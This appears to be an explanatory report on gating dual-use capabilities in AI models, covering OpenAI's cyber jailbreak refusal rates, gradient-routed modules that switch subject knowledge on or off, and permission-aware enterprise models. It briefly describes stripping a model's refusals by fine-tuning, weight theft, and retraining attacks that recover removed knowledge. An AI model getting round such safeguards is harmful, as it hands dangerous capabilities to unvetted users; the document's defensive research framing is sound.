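Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Still, the model's quickest run took only 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Alert defenders at a real company might have stopped it, but few people would want that model freely available with its safeguards off.

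So OpenAI had to put a strong gate on Astra, whatever it did for vetted users. It slowed the release to add protections and trained the model to resist jailbreaks more firmly. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is why the protections outside the model matter. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get stricter rules and monitoring that takes in more context. The company also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute.

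The firmer refusals are probably the greatest benefit OpenAI gets from having two models. If Astra also had to serve penetration testers, OpenAI could not have trained it to refuse so much of their work. But refusals give little protection if someone steals the weights. Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with further training, and a thief could presumably do the same to Astra. The thief would then have most of what GPT-6 Cyber offers without needing access to it. Filtering would protect better against theft, but it may suit cybersecurity less than any other subject.

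Special versions also fall behind newer general models. Less than a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, Astra overtook it on ExploitGym, and the special version of Astra took another two months to arrive. In the meantime, a researcher in the Red tier had a model that would do nearly everything she asked, but the more capable Astra was built to refuse her. GPT-6 Cyber also fell behind quickly. By 1 December, less than four weeks after its launch, the AI Security Institute had already published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's vetted users don't have to wait, because Mythos and Fable are released together.

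## Can one training run produce versions for many user groups?

Filtered versions avoid the delay that affects OpenAI's special cyber versions, but each one needs its own training run. In July 2026 Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio or Anthropic, published a method designed to avoid both problems, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They train one network once and keep knowledge of each restricted subject in a separate part of it, which the provider can switch on for some users and off for others.

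### Teaching one part of a network at a time

An earlier design, DEMix (Gururangan et al., 2021), has a separate block in each layer for each subject in the training data. Switching off one subject's blocks gives roughly the model that training without that subject would have produced. But the blocks are all the same size and there is no large general block, so each has to learn much of the language separately.

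A later approach changes how a network learns. The gradient is the set of changes to the weights that would improve the network's predictions on a batch of text, and ordinary training applies it to the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, blocked parts of the gradient depending on the text, so that some text could change only certain weights. (Wybitul, who later proposed the credential framework, was one of the main contributors.)

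The researchers also found that when part of a network starts to specialise, it picks up related material that nobody has labelled, an effect they call absorption. In one test, they confined what a network learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal activity. That number also became linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had done nothing special with those words. Absorption could help with restricted subjects, because no developer can label every relevant sentence.

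Shilov and colleagues refined the method in the experiments that removed knowledge of biology and Spanish. Text labelled as restricted changed only a reserved set of weights. Text labelled as general trained the network with those weights set to zero, so the other weights had to work without them. Text with an uncertain label changed all the weights. After training, the researchers deleted the reserved weights.

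When the labels missed some of the Spanish stories, this network learned Spanish more slowly than a filtered network did, but its English was somewhat worse. In the biology experiment, the method slowed general learning by 6%, and undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of retraining, about as many as undoing filtering took. Each network had only one removable part, but a provider with several restricted subjects and several kinds of customer needs more.

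### How GRAM works

Each layer of a language model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which researchers think holds much of the model's factual knowledge. GRAM keeps a large MLP, the core, and adds a small module beside it for each restricted subject. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

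h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer and h_out is the list leaving it. E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

During training, the subject of the text determines which parts help to predict it and which parts learn from it.

| Text | Parts that help to predict it | Parts that learn from it |
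|---|---|---|
| General | The core, and sometimes one module picked at random | Every part that is on |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core only some of the time |

The core covers grammar and basic biology, so the virology module has room for what is specific to virology. Activating random modules on general text trains the core to work with or without them.

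Suppose a provider has trained a network with four modules and serves a vaccine laboratory, a firm that defends hospital computers, and the public.

| User group | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine laboratory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Security firm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a given input, the core might contribute 2.0 to one of the numbers a layer produces, the virology module 0.7 and the cybersecurity module −0.4. The layer would then pass on 2.7 in the laboratory's version, 1.6 in the security firm's and 2.0 in the public's. Similar differences in every layer together make the laboratory's version better at virology.

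When the vaccine researcher asks about viral surface proteins, her account sets the switches before the network processes her question. A stranger can't turn on the virology module with a clever prompt, because text doesn't control the switches. But a stolen login would still work, and a thief who copied the whole network would get every module. For the same reason, a provider would have to delete the modules before publishing the public version.

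One training run with four modules gives 16 capability profiles, because each module can be on or off. Modules can also be partly on. When Roland and colleagues raised a module's m gradually from 0 to 1, performance on its subject rose smoothly and performance on general text stayed level. A provider could in principle give a user partial access to a subject, although it isn't obvious which uses of a partly enabled virology module would be safe.

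### Measuring what a version has lost

Roland and colleagues score each version by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the same difference in loss can represent a little training or a lot. They therefore convert the difference into a compute ratio.

They first train an ordinary network, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each subject as training proceeds. They fit a curve to these records:

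L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit. Running the curve backwards, L⁻¹ gives the step at which the baseline reached a particular loss. The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is then

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline on D)

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers is 2.68 at step 10,000 and 2.50 at the end. A version with a loss of 2.68 on those papers has a compute ratio of 0.5, because it predicts them as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A good version has a ratio near 1 on general text (the core score) and on subjects its users may access (the retained score), and as low a ratio as possible on other subjects (the removed score).

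In this example, a version with a removed score of 0.5 has a loss only about 7% higher than the baseline's, so the score does not mean that the version has half of the baseline's virology. Even a network that has never trained on virology papers can predict much of their text, because most of the words are ordinary scientific English. The filtered network is therefore a better standard for judging GRAM than a score of zero.

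### Children's stories with the aliens switched off

The first experiment used two million short stories written by a language model, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The researchers trained a network with 26 million weights on all the stories, then compared it with five networks trained on filtered data. One of the five was trained without any of the four topics, and each of the others was trained with just one of the four included.

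The two approaches gave almost the same results. On alien stories, the GRAM network scored 0.99 with its aliens module on and 0.69 with it off, the same as the networks filtered to keep and to remove those stories. Averaged over the five profiles, GRAM had a core score of 0.94 and a retained score of 0.95, while filtering scored 0.96 on both.

Turning off the aliens module changed what the network wrote. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The network continued the story with a small glowing alien when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

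DEMix did badly on the same stories, scoring 0.25 on general text and 0.18 on retained topics. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a shared core, which left a block for a rare topic with too little text to learn the language from. That makes DEMix a poor fit for dual-use subjects, which are a small fraction of any training set.

The stories also show a tradeoff between clean separation and performance. As the researchers let the core learn from more of the restricted text, performance improved on everything, including the knowledge they wanted to remove.

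| How often the core learned from restricted text | Core | Retained | Removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The researchers settled on 30% for the stories and 50% for the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method when it says the general weights are frozen whenever the text is restricted. In the main experiment, training still updated those weights on half of the restricted batches.

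*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), a paper on a similar design, separates three claims: that a restricted part is not used in the computation when access is denied, that training changed only that part, and that the part is useful. GRAM ensures the first but deliberately relaxes the second. Turning off the virology module therefore doesn't by itself prove that the core contains no virology, and only testing can show how much is left.

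### Four real subjects

The main experiment used networks with 800 million weights. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's specialised code. Each restricted subject made up about 0.25% of the data.

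Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three other ways of making five profiles, one with no restricted subjects and four with one each. Filtering trained five separate networks. The adapter method trained one network on general text only, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. Unlearning started with the baseline and suppressed the unwanted subjects with MaxEnt, which makes the network's predictions on them as uncertain as possible. To imitate an attacker, the researchers then retrained every version on about half a million tokens from each removed subject.

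| Method | Core | Retained | Removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Unlearning looked best until retraining restored almost all the suppressed knowledge, as in the earlier studies. GRAM resisted retraining much better, though slightly less well than filtering or adapters. It also lowered performance on general text by a few points.

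GRAM's higher retained score is not good evidence that it teaches a subject better than filtering does. Its network trained on the restricted text three or four times as often as an ordinary run would. How the researchers grouped batches at this size probably also lowered the filtered networks' retained scores. The authors plausibly suggest that learning several restricted subjects together helped too, but this comparison can't isolate that effect.

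Another option was to fine-tune a complete copy of the general network for each group. This did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, and on the children's stories it had the best retained score of any method, 1.03. But the provider then has to keep a full set of weights on its computers for every group, including groups that rarely use theirs.

The average removed score conceals large differences between subjects. These are the scores with only virology switched on:

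| Removed subject | GRAM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The adapter method's base network had never trained on the cybersecurity papers, yet it predicted them as well as the baseline did 72% of the way through the baseline's training. Those papers cover operating systems, networks and cryptography, and a network can apparently learn much of what it needs to predict them from ordinary code and computer science. Lisp, by contrast, has its own syntax, which a network can't learn from other material. GRAM therefore comes close to matching filtering on cybersecurity, but filtering itself removes little of that knowledge. This is a serious limitation because cybersecurity is one of the subjects providers most want to control.

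When a subject does separate into its own module, turning that module off mainly hurts the network's predictions of words tied to the subject. The researchers examined a sentence about how the herpes virus HSV-1 lies dormant in the body. With the virology module off, the network got much worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed on the ordinary words around them.

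### Does it work in larger networks?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. Each network kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The table lists the filtering score first and the GRAM score second.

| Weights | Core | Retained (virology) | Removed | Removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
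| 50 million | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 1.05 / 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.01 / 1.51 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every network size, and both methods removed knowledge more effectively in larger networks. The researchers suspect that small networks use most of their capacity for general language, which helps with every subject, while large ones also learn details that only the restricted text contains. A large network would therefore lose more when that text is left out.

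The improvement is relative to a baseline that is also getting better. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger networks are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A provider worried about what a user could do with the public version would care about that absolute level, and a falling compute ratio doesn't show that the public version is safe.

Much of the larger networks' apparent gain in resistance to retraining could come from the fixed amount of text given to the simulated attacker. The attacker always had about half a million tokens, equal to roughly a fifth of the smallest network's training text on each subject but only about 0.2% of the largest network's. The authors expect that someone with more text or computing power would recover part of a removed subject even from a filtered network.

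GRAM's retained score of 1.51 at 5 billion weights is a clear outlier, since filtering scored 1.01 and adapters scored 1.05. A score above 1 means that the version beat the baseline, and 1.51 would mean that the baseline needed about 50% more training to match it. Roland and colleagues don't believe GRAM is that good.

The researchers trace the anomaly to a change in procedure. A large training run adds up the changes from many small batches before it adjusts the weights. In the smaller networks, all the batches in a group followed the same rule about which parts to update. This held down GRAM's retained scores, so the researchers compensated by using the restricted text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-weight network, they fixed the problem by mixing batches with different rules in each group, but they kept the extra restricted text.

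A check on a model with 200 million weights supports this explanation. Changing to mixed groups, without any extra text, raised GRAM's retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed score almost unchanged. The anomaly therefore gives little reason to doubt the removal. However, the researchers did the largest run only once, and it didn't test GRAM exactly as they would now use it.

### Why not use adapters?

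Adapters did as well as GRAM in almost all of these tests and were slightly better at removing subjects. This is because the base network never trains on restricted text, so without an adapter it is a filtered model, and the adapter only has to add the missing subject. A small set of weights can learn from 40 million tokens. In the main experiment, each adapter had about as many weights as a GRAM module.

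It hardly matters whether the extra weights are modules or adapters. In a test using models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM with adapters instead of modules, and trained a frozen base with modules instead of adapters. Each training procedure gave much the same results with either kind of part. GRAM differs from the frozen-base method because its core and modules are trained together from the start.

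That mattered when a user needed several subjects at once. The researchers switched on all four parts, a combination that had not been used in training with either method.

| Method | Parts switched on | Core | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Virology only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GRAM | All four | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Adapters | Virology only | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Adapters | All four | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The adapters lost a lot of performance, even on general text, while GRAM lost a little. Roland and colleagues say GRAM's capabilities combine cleanly, which slightly overstates the result because its score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90, but its advantage over adapters is large. They don't have a clear explanation for this advantage. Perhaps GRAM's core learned to work with the modules because they were attached at random during training on general text, whereas the adapters were added after the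 base network was frozen.

How much this matters depends on the customers. A vaccine laboratory needs only virology knowledge, so one adapter would be enough. A government agency responsible for biological, nuclear and computer security might need three. A provider could train one joint adapter for a common combination, but GRAM is more attractive if there are many combinations or they are hard to predict.

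The method may also work with more subjects. On the children's stories, the researchers increased the number of topics from four to 20. The core score stayed around 0.88, retained topics scored around 0.9, and removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. This is encouraging, but topics in children's stories are probably easier to separate than neighbouring fields of biology.

### When half the labels are missing

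All these methods rely on labels to identify the restricted text, and the evidence on filtering shows how much a classifier can miss. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding the labels on half of the training data for networks with 400 million weights. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module and let the whole network learn from it.

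With all the restricted parts off, GRAM's removed score (lower is better) was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. With those two methods, the general network had learned the restricted subjects from the unlabelled text. In GRAM, the modules had already started specialising on the labelled half, and they seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled half too. GRAM's core score was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99 for the other two.

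This is the best argument for GRAM, because real labels are never complete. It is also the only test in which GRAM removed knowledge much better than filtering. But retraining on restricted text raised GRAM's score to 0.76 while filtering stayed at 0.85, so GRAM's advantage shrank from 0.25 to 0.09. The researchers also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as virology in unusual wording or a dangerous detail in a harmless article. If the labelled text contains nothing similar, the module may not absorb the knowledge in those documents.

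In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used a different approach that can switch off knowledge from much smaller units, such as single articles. They trained a network with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles and gave each article its own combination of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. A set of shared neurons learned from every article. Details found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's neurons, and turning those neurons off removed the details about as well as retraining without the article.

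Facts that appeared in several articles survived in the shared neurons. This is appropriate when a publisher withdraws one article, but not when the aim is to remove virology, because the same facts recur across thousands of papers. The method can also treat a whole collection as one unit. After the researchers turned off the neurons for the Harry Potter books, the network relearned the text no faster than one that had never trained on it. Covering a scientific subject this way would require grouping its scattered documents before training, so the problem of labels would return.

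### Can the separation survive the rest of training?

GRAM's experiments covered only networks trained to predict text. Commercial models also go through instruction training, which teaches them to answer questions and follow directions, and nobody yet knows how to do this to a GRAM network without blurring the boundary between core and modules. A training conversation about a sick patient, for example, might draw on the virology module or teach the core some virology. Loss is also an indirect measure of danger, because a version that predicts virology papers poorly could still help with a particular laboratory task, and one that predicts them well could be useless for laboratory work.

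*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence on both points. It applies a related method to three finished models of roughly 26 to 35 billion weights, much larger than any GRAM network. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer and trained the model to send text on a hazardous subject mainly to those experts. They could then delete the new experts to make a public version.

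They tested the results on WMDP-Bio, the dual-use biology questions on which guessing scores 25%. The figures below are for Qwen3.5, a Chinese model.

| Version | Score on dual-use biology |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% |
| New experts deleted, then light unlearning | 32.4% |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% |
| Instruction training with the experts attached, then deletion | 42.8% |
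| Deletion first, then the same instruction training | 63.0% |

One network can evidently serve both groups here, since attaching the experts raises the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But deletion alone left most of the knowledge in the network, and the unlearning step removed more of it than deletion did. This is a weakness of starting with a finished model, whose other weights have already learned the subject. GRAM avoids it by separating the subjects from the beginning, which requires a new training run.

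The instruction-tuning results suggest that a provider should keep the restricted experts attached until instruction tuning is over, because text related to biology then mostly changes the experts that the provider will delete. The last row shows a risk of publishing the public version, since customers would fine-tune it without those experts. Instruction tuning in that state restored about 60% of the lost score, even though the data contained no life-science material.

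So the separation was fairly durable when the provider did the fine-tuning and much less so when a customer did. Jin and colleagues call their method the only one that keeps the knowledge out under later fine-tuning, but their best figures come from fine-tuning before deletion, which a customer can't do. They also didn't test an attacker who retrains the model on biology text.

Removing the biology experts also removed some related knowledge. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU, the broad exam, but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the models' score. A doctor using the public version would notice this more than an accountant would. GRAM has the same problem, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible where a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a useful one.

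Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted the work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models can learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that a user would have to give the model a great deal of virology to reason from, and that a provider running the model on its own computers could detect this. That answer is reasonable for a hosted service, but it relies on the kind of monitoring that GRAM was supposed to make less important.

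Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it isn't sure it ever will. The largest model tested so far had 5 billion weights, and building the method into a commercial training system would take considerable engineering.

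## How can a company's model respect who may read which documents?

GRAM separates subjects that a provider has to find in a huge mass of public text. A company that trains a model on its own files has an easier job in one respect, because each file already has an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. But the company needs stricter protection. Revealing even one colleague's salary to an intern is a breach, whereas a few facts about viruses make a public model hardly more dangerous.

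Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) explain in *Position* why such leaks are hard to catch. A model fine-tuned on personnel files can reveal a pay policy without copying any document. Software that scans answers for sensitive content can't determine whether a sentence came from a file the reader isn't allowed to open. Leaks can also happen by accident, when an employee asks an ordinary question.

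Telling the model the access rules isn't dependable either. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites an earlier test in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, had trouble following several rules that interacted. Almheiri and colleagues instead trained models to follow job roles, but *Role-Conditioned Refusals* notes that their datasets were small and simplified. It is safer to control which documents can affect an answer.

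### A strict rule for fine-tuned models

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company fine-tune a public model on its internal documents and give the fine-tuned model only to users who may read every one of those documents. If Alice and Charlie may read them all but Bob may not, only Alice and Charlie get the model.

This full-authorisation rule is attractive because it doesn't depend on preventing the model from leaking its training data. Even if Alice extracted every training document word for word, she would only get text she could already open.

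The rule is stricter than necessary in many cases. If Bob lacks permission for one document out of 10,000, the model might never reveal anything from it, but nobody can guarantee this. The best-known mathematical protection, differential privacy, adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. But a confidential plan may appear in hundreds of related emails and reports, and Bhatt and colleagues argue that hiding the whole group would take so much noise that the model would be of little use. The strict rule therefore seems reasonable when even one leak is unacceptable.

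A model shared by a group can train only on documents that every member may read, so adding users usually means removing documents. If a company of 100 people has 1,000 general documents that everyone may read, 5,000 sales documents for its 30 sales staff, and 2,000 personnel documents for its five personnel staff, a model shared by the whole company can train only on the 1,000 general documents.

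| Model for | Users | Documents it may train on | Users × documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Sales staff | 30 | 6,000 | 180,000 |
| Personnel staff | 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

An administrator can name the group, and the software collects the documents that all its members may read. If the administrator has no preference, Microsoft's method tries each distinct access list. It gathers every document that everyone on the list may read, adds anyone else who may read all of those documents, and multiplies the number of users by the number of documents. It then chooses the combination with the highest product, which in this example gives the sales model.

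Guaranteeing the best combination can take too long in a large company, but this shortcut should usually find it where a few groups control most of the files. Microsoft offers an early version in Copilot Tuning, a service that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. Multiplying users by documents is a crude measure of value, though. In this example, the personnel staff would have to use the public model, even though they might benefit most from a special one. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to important users or documents as a later improvement.

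### How many versions would a company need?

To give every employee a model trained on everything she may read, the company needs a version for each permission set. If it divides its files into *m* collections, each with its own access list, every collection doubles the number of possible sets, up to 2ᵐ, as with capability profiles. Ten collections could therefore require 1,024 models, including the public model for people who may read none of the collections.

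The number of possible permission sets soon becomes unmanageable. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues ran experiments with 79 code repositories, which allow about 6 × 10²³ sets (*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, 2023).

But 2ᵐ is the maximum, and a real company would stay far below it. A firm with 200 employees can't have more than 200 different permission sets in use, however many collections it has, and most people in a department probably share the same one. The harder problem may be that permission sets keep changing. Each time someone joins a project, she may need a combination of collections for which the company has no model.

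Özgür and Uygun (2024), in *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications*, propose a more manageable scheme based on roles and clearance levels. Their example has four roles (personnel, accounting, IT and normal user) and five levels, from unclassified to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. They would train a mixture-of-experts model with one expert for each pairing of role and level, or 20 experts in total. A fifth role would add five more. When a user asks a question, the system uses only the experts that her roles and clearance allow.

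The saving comes from training parts and combining them on demand, instead of training every combination. But Özgür and Uygun report no experiments, so they don't show how well 20 experts would work together.

### One expert for each collection

Tiwari and colleagues built and tested a design of this kind. They started with a public language model and trained one small adapter, or expert, on each collection. They left all the other weights unchanged, so each collection could affect only its own expert. Ten collections need ten experts, which the system can combine to match any of the 1,024 possible permission sets when a request arrives.

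They also defined exactly what it would mean for restricted documents to have no effect. Let D and D′ be two versions of the company's files that are identical in every collection a user may read, but may differ in all the others. Train one model on each. The design is secure if, for every question x and the user's permission set a,

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Here M means the probabilities the model gives to all its possible answers. In other words, the company could rewrite every file the intern isn't allowed to see and retrain the model, and he would notice no difference. Security researchers call this property non-interference.

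Switching off the forbidden experts is not quite enough. The router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model normally learns from all the training data, so its choices among the permitted experts could still reveal something about the forbidden documents.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose experts using only information from collections the user may read. Their system compares the user's text with each permitted collection and picks the three most relevant experts, favoring those trained on more data. It then combines the three experts' predictions of the next word, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text best so far.

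One of the paper's faster selection methods seems to fall slightly short of its own definition, which allows no leaks at all. The method sorts all the collections into clusters in advance, including those a particular user may not read, so a forbidden document could affect which permitted experts the system considers. Any leak through this route would be tiny.

The researchers tested the design on posts from 50 Reddit forums and on the 79 code repositories, treating each as a separate collection. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With access to a single forum, the model's perplexity was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's. The gain was small because one forum is usually irrelevant to the text being predicted. With access to all 50, perplexity was 38% lower, compared with 48% for an insecure model trained on everything. On code, the reduction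 was between 44% and 62%, compared with roughly 75% for the insecure model.

So the separation reduces quality somewhat, but a user with broad access gets most of the benefit of training on the company's files. The design added at most 1.9% to the time taken to produce an answer, but this was with the three experts running at the same time on three processors. Each processor needed up to 13% more memory than the ordinary model, so the three together needed up to about 3.4 times as much. Merging the three experts into one before running it avoids most of this extra computation and memory, but it reduced the largest improvement on the Reddit posts from 38% to 29%.

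These were small models, GPT-2 and OPT, and lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers about a company's business. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a much larger network, with up to 37 billion weights. It considers several organisations that want to build a model together without showing each other their data. Each trains its own expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so that the experts can work together without having trained together. Each also trains the part of the router that decides when to use its expert.

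Shi and colleagues tested this using seven collections as stand-ins for private data, including news, code and educational texts. Across 31 tests, the combined model scored on average 41% higher, in relative terms, than the public model. Anyone running the model can leave out an expert, and that expert's data then no longer affects the answers. The researchers give restricting data to authorised users as one purpose, but they tested the combined model's quality more than its resistance to attempts to extract a secret. The experts are also far bigger than adapters, so they suit a few large collections better than 79 repositories.

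The results from both Tiwari and Shi's *FlexOlmo* suggest that experts added to a public model afterwards can hold a company's material separately and still be useful. This helps answer an objection. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical, because restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate from general ability. That problem is serious for virology, which a model learns along with the rest of biology, but much less so for a company's files, because the public model already has the general ability before it sees any of them.

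### Hiding what only one model has learned

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) describes a way to let even restricted documents improve the model for everyone. An expert trained on one department's emails may see too few to learn how the company writes. The method is meant to teach a model such general habits from all the files without revealing their secrets.

A company can divide its departments or other access groups into two halves and train a separate model on each half. When writing an answer, the system combines the models' predictions and favours words to which both give a high probability. Both models learn the company's usual phrases, but only one learns a secret confined to a single group, so the system is less likely to reveal it.

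Suppose the text is "Her salary is", and a model trained on personnel files gives the correct figure a probability of 90%. Another model, which has never seen those files, gives it 0.1%. An ordinary average would be about 45%, and the combined model would probably reveal the salary. DOMBA can instead use the smaller probability. It must then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 100%, which might raise that of the correct salary to around 1%.

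The real calculation uses relative probabilities. The system divides each word's probability by the typical probability that the same model gives to words at that point in the text. If r₁ and r₂ are the two models' relative probabilities for a word, the combined model's relative probability r satisfies

r ≤ γ × min(r₁, r₂)

The combined model can favour a word only a little more than the less informed model does. The factor γ is small when the two models agree about most words. Segal and colleagues also prove that no other way of combining the two models can guarantee a tighter limit for the worst-affected word. The largest factor in their tests was 4.69, compared with about 13 billion for ordinary averaging.

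This protection would also hide a secret from people who are allowed to know it. So for each access group, the researchers take the model that was not trained on the group's files and fine-tune it on those files. Both models have then been trained on the files, so the system can reveal the group's secrets to its members.

The DOMBA paper tested its method on recipes for 10 kinds of dish and reviews of 50 films, treating each dish or film as an access group. The secrets were ingredients typical of one dish and the names of cast members. An attacker used the model's probabilities to try to tell real secrets from false ones, and was scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

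| Method | Perplexity on permitted text (recipes / films) | Attacker's score (recipes / films) |
|---|---|---|
| One insecure model trained on everything | 15.6 / 41.6 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 / 42.5 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| A separate model for each group | 27.9 / 54.2 | Not measured, since each model saw only its own group's files |

DOMBA predicted text almost as well as the insecure model and much better than the separate models, which each had little training data. The result is impressive, although the base model had only 117 million weights. The attacker still did better than chance, particularly on films. The limit also applies to each word fragment separately, so small increases in probability could multiply over a longer secret. DOMBA makes secrets much less likely to appear but, unlike non-interference, doesn't rule them out.

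Its biggest weakness is the assumption that the two halves share no secrets. Salaries, for example, appear in both personnel files and payroll accounts. If the company put the personnel and payroll departments in different halves, both models would learn the salaries and the system would treat them as common knowledge. The company would have to put departments that share secrets in the same half. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to be able to do this because an organisation's documents cover varied topics, but they didn't test it on a real organisation. It could be difficult in a company where finance, legal and management staff work on the same confidential projects.

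### How would an auditor check the separation?

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal test and a practical test of whether such a system works. In the formal test, an answer respects a user's permissions if the model produced it using only general weights and weights trained on collections the user may read. The system passes if every answer to every user meets this condition.

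This test checks how the model produced an answer, not what it contains. That is sensible because the intern might guess a salary correctly or find it in a document he is allowed to read, and neither would be a fault in the model. But the proof assumes that the software identifies users correctly and switches on the right weights, so an auditor also has to test the running system.

In the practical test, the auditor asks a question about the personnel files twice, first posing as an employee who may read them and then as one who may not. The system passes if the first answer is better by a chosen margin. Jayaraman and colleagues consider an accuracy gap of more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to show that the controls are working.

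They tried this on a system with one adapter per collection and compared three ways of serving a user who may read two collections. The system could switch on both adapters and average their effects inside the network, merge the two adapters into one beforehand, or use another adapter trained on both collections. The table gives the average accuracy gap for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions or text | Both adapters on | Merged adapter | Adapter trained on both |
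|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use science (WMDP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| News stories (RCV1) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Training on both collections worked best every time, but it can again require up to 2ᵐ adapters. Switching on several existing adapters avoids that problem, but quality collapsed when Jayaraman and colleagues used more than two. Switching on four adapters at once caused a similar loss in GRAM. Tiwari's system had less trouble, perhaps because it used only the three most relevant experts and combined their finished predictions.

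The table also shows a flaw in the practical test, since a low score doesn't prove that anything leaked. With both adapters on, the system scored only 0.03 on news stories, far below the 0.2 margin, even though it never used a forbidden adapter. The gap was small because the permitted adapters interfered with each other, so the authorised user got poor answers too.

A system can score well and still leak restricted information. If authorised users get 90% of the answers right and unauthorised users get 40%, the system passes easily, but the 40% could come from lucky guesses, general knowledge or the restricted files. To tell these apart, the auditor would need to ask the same questions of a model that had never been trained on those files.

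Jayaraman and colleagues prefer another measure, based on how models usually predict their training documents better than other documents. The auditor gives the system documents from a permitted collection and a forbidden one, and checks whether the two can be told apart by how well the system predicts them. With one collection switched on, the best versions of this test separated the two almost perfectly. This is better evidence, because a model that had also trained on the forbidden collection would predict both well. But the result is an average over many documents, so one misplaced salary file would barely change it.

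### Keeping the documents outside the weights

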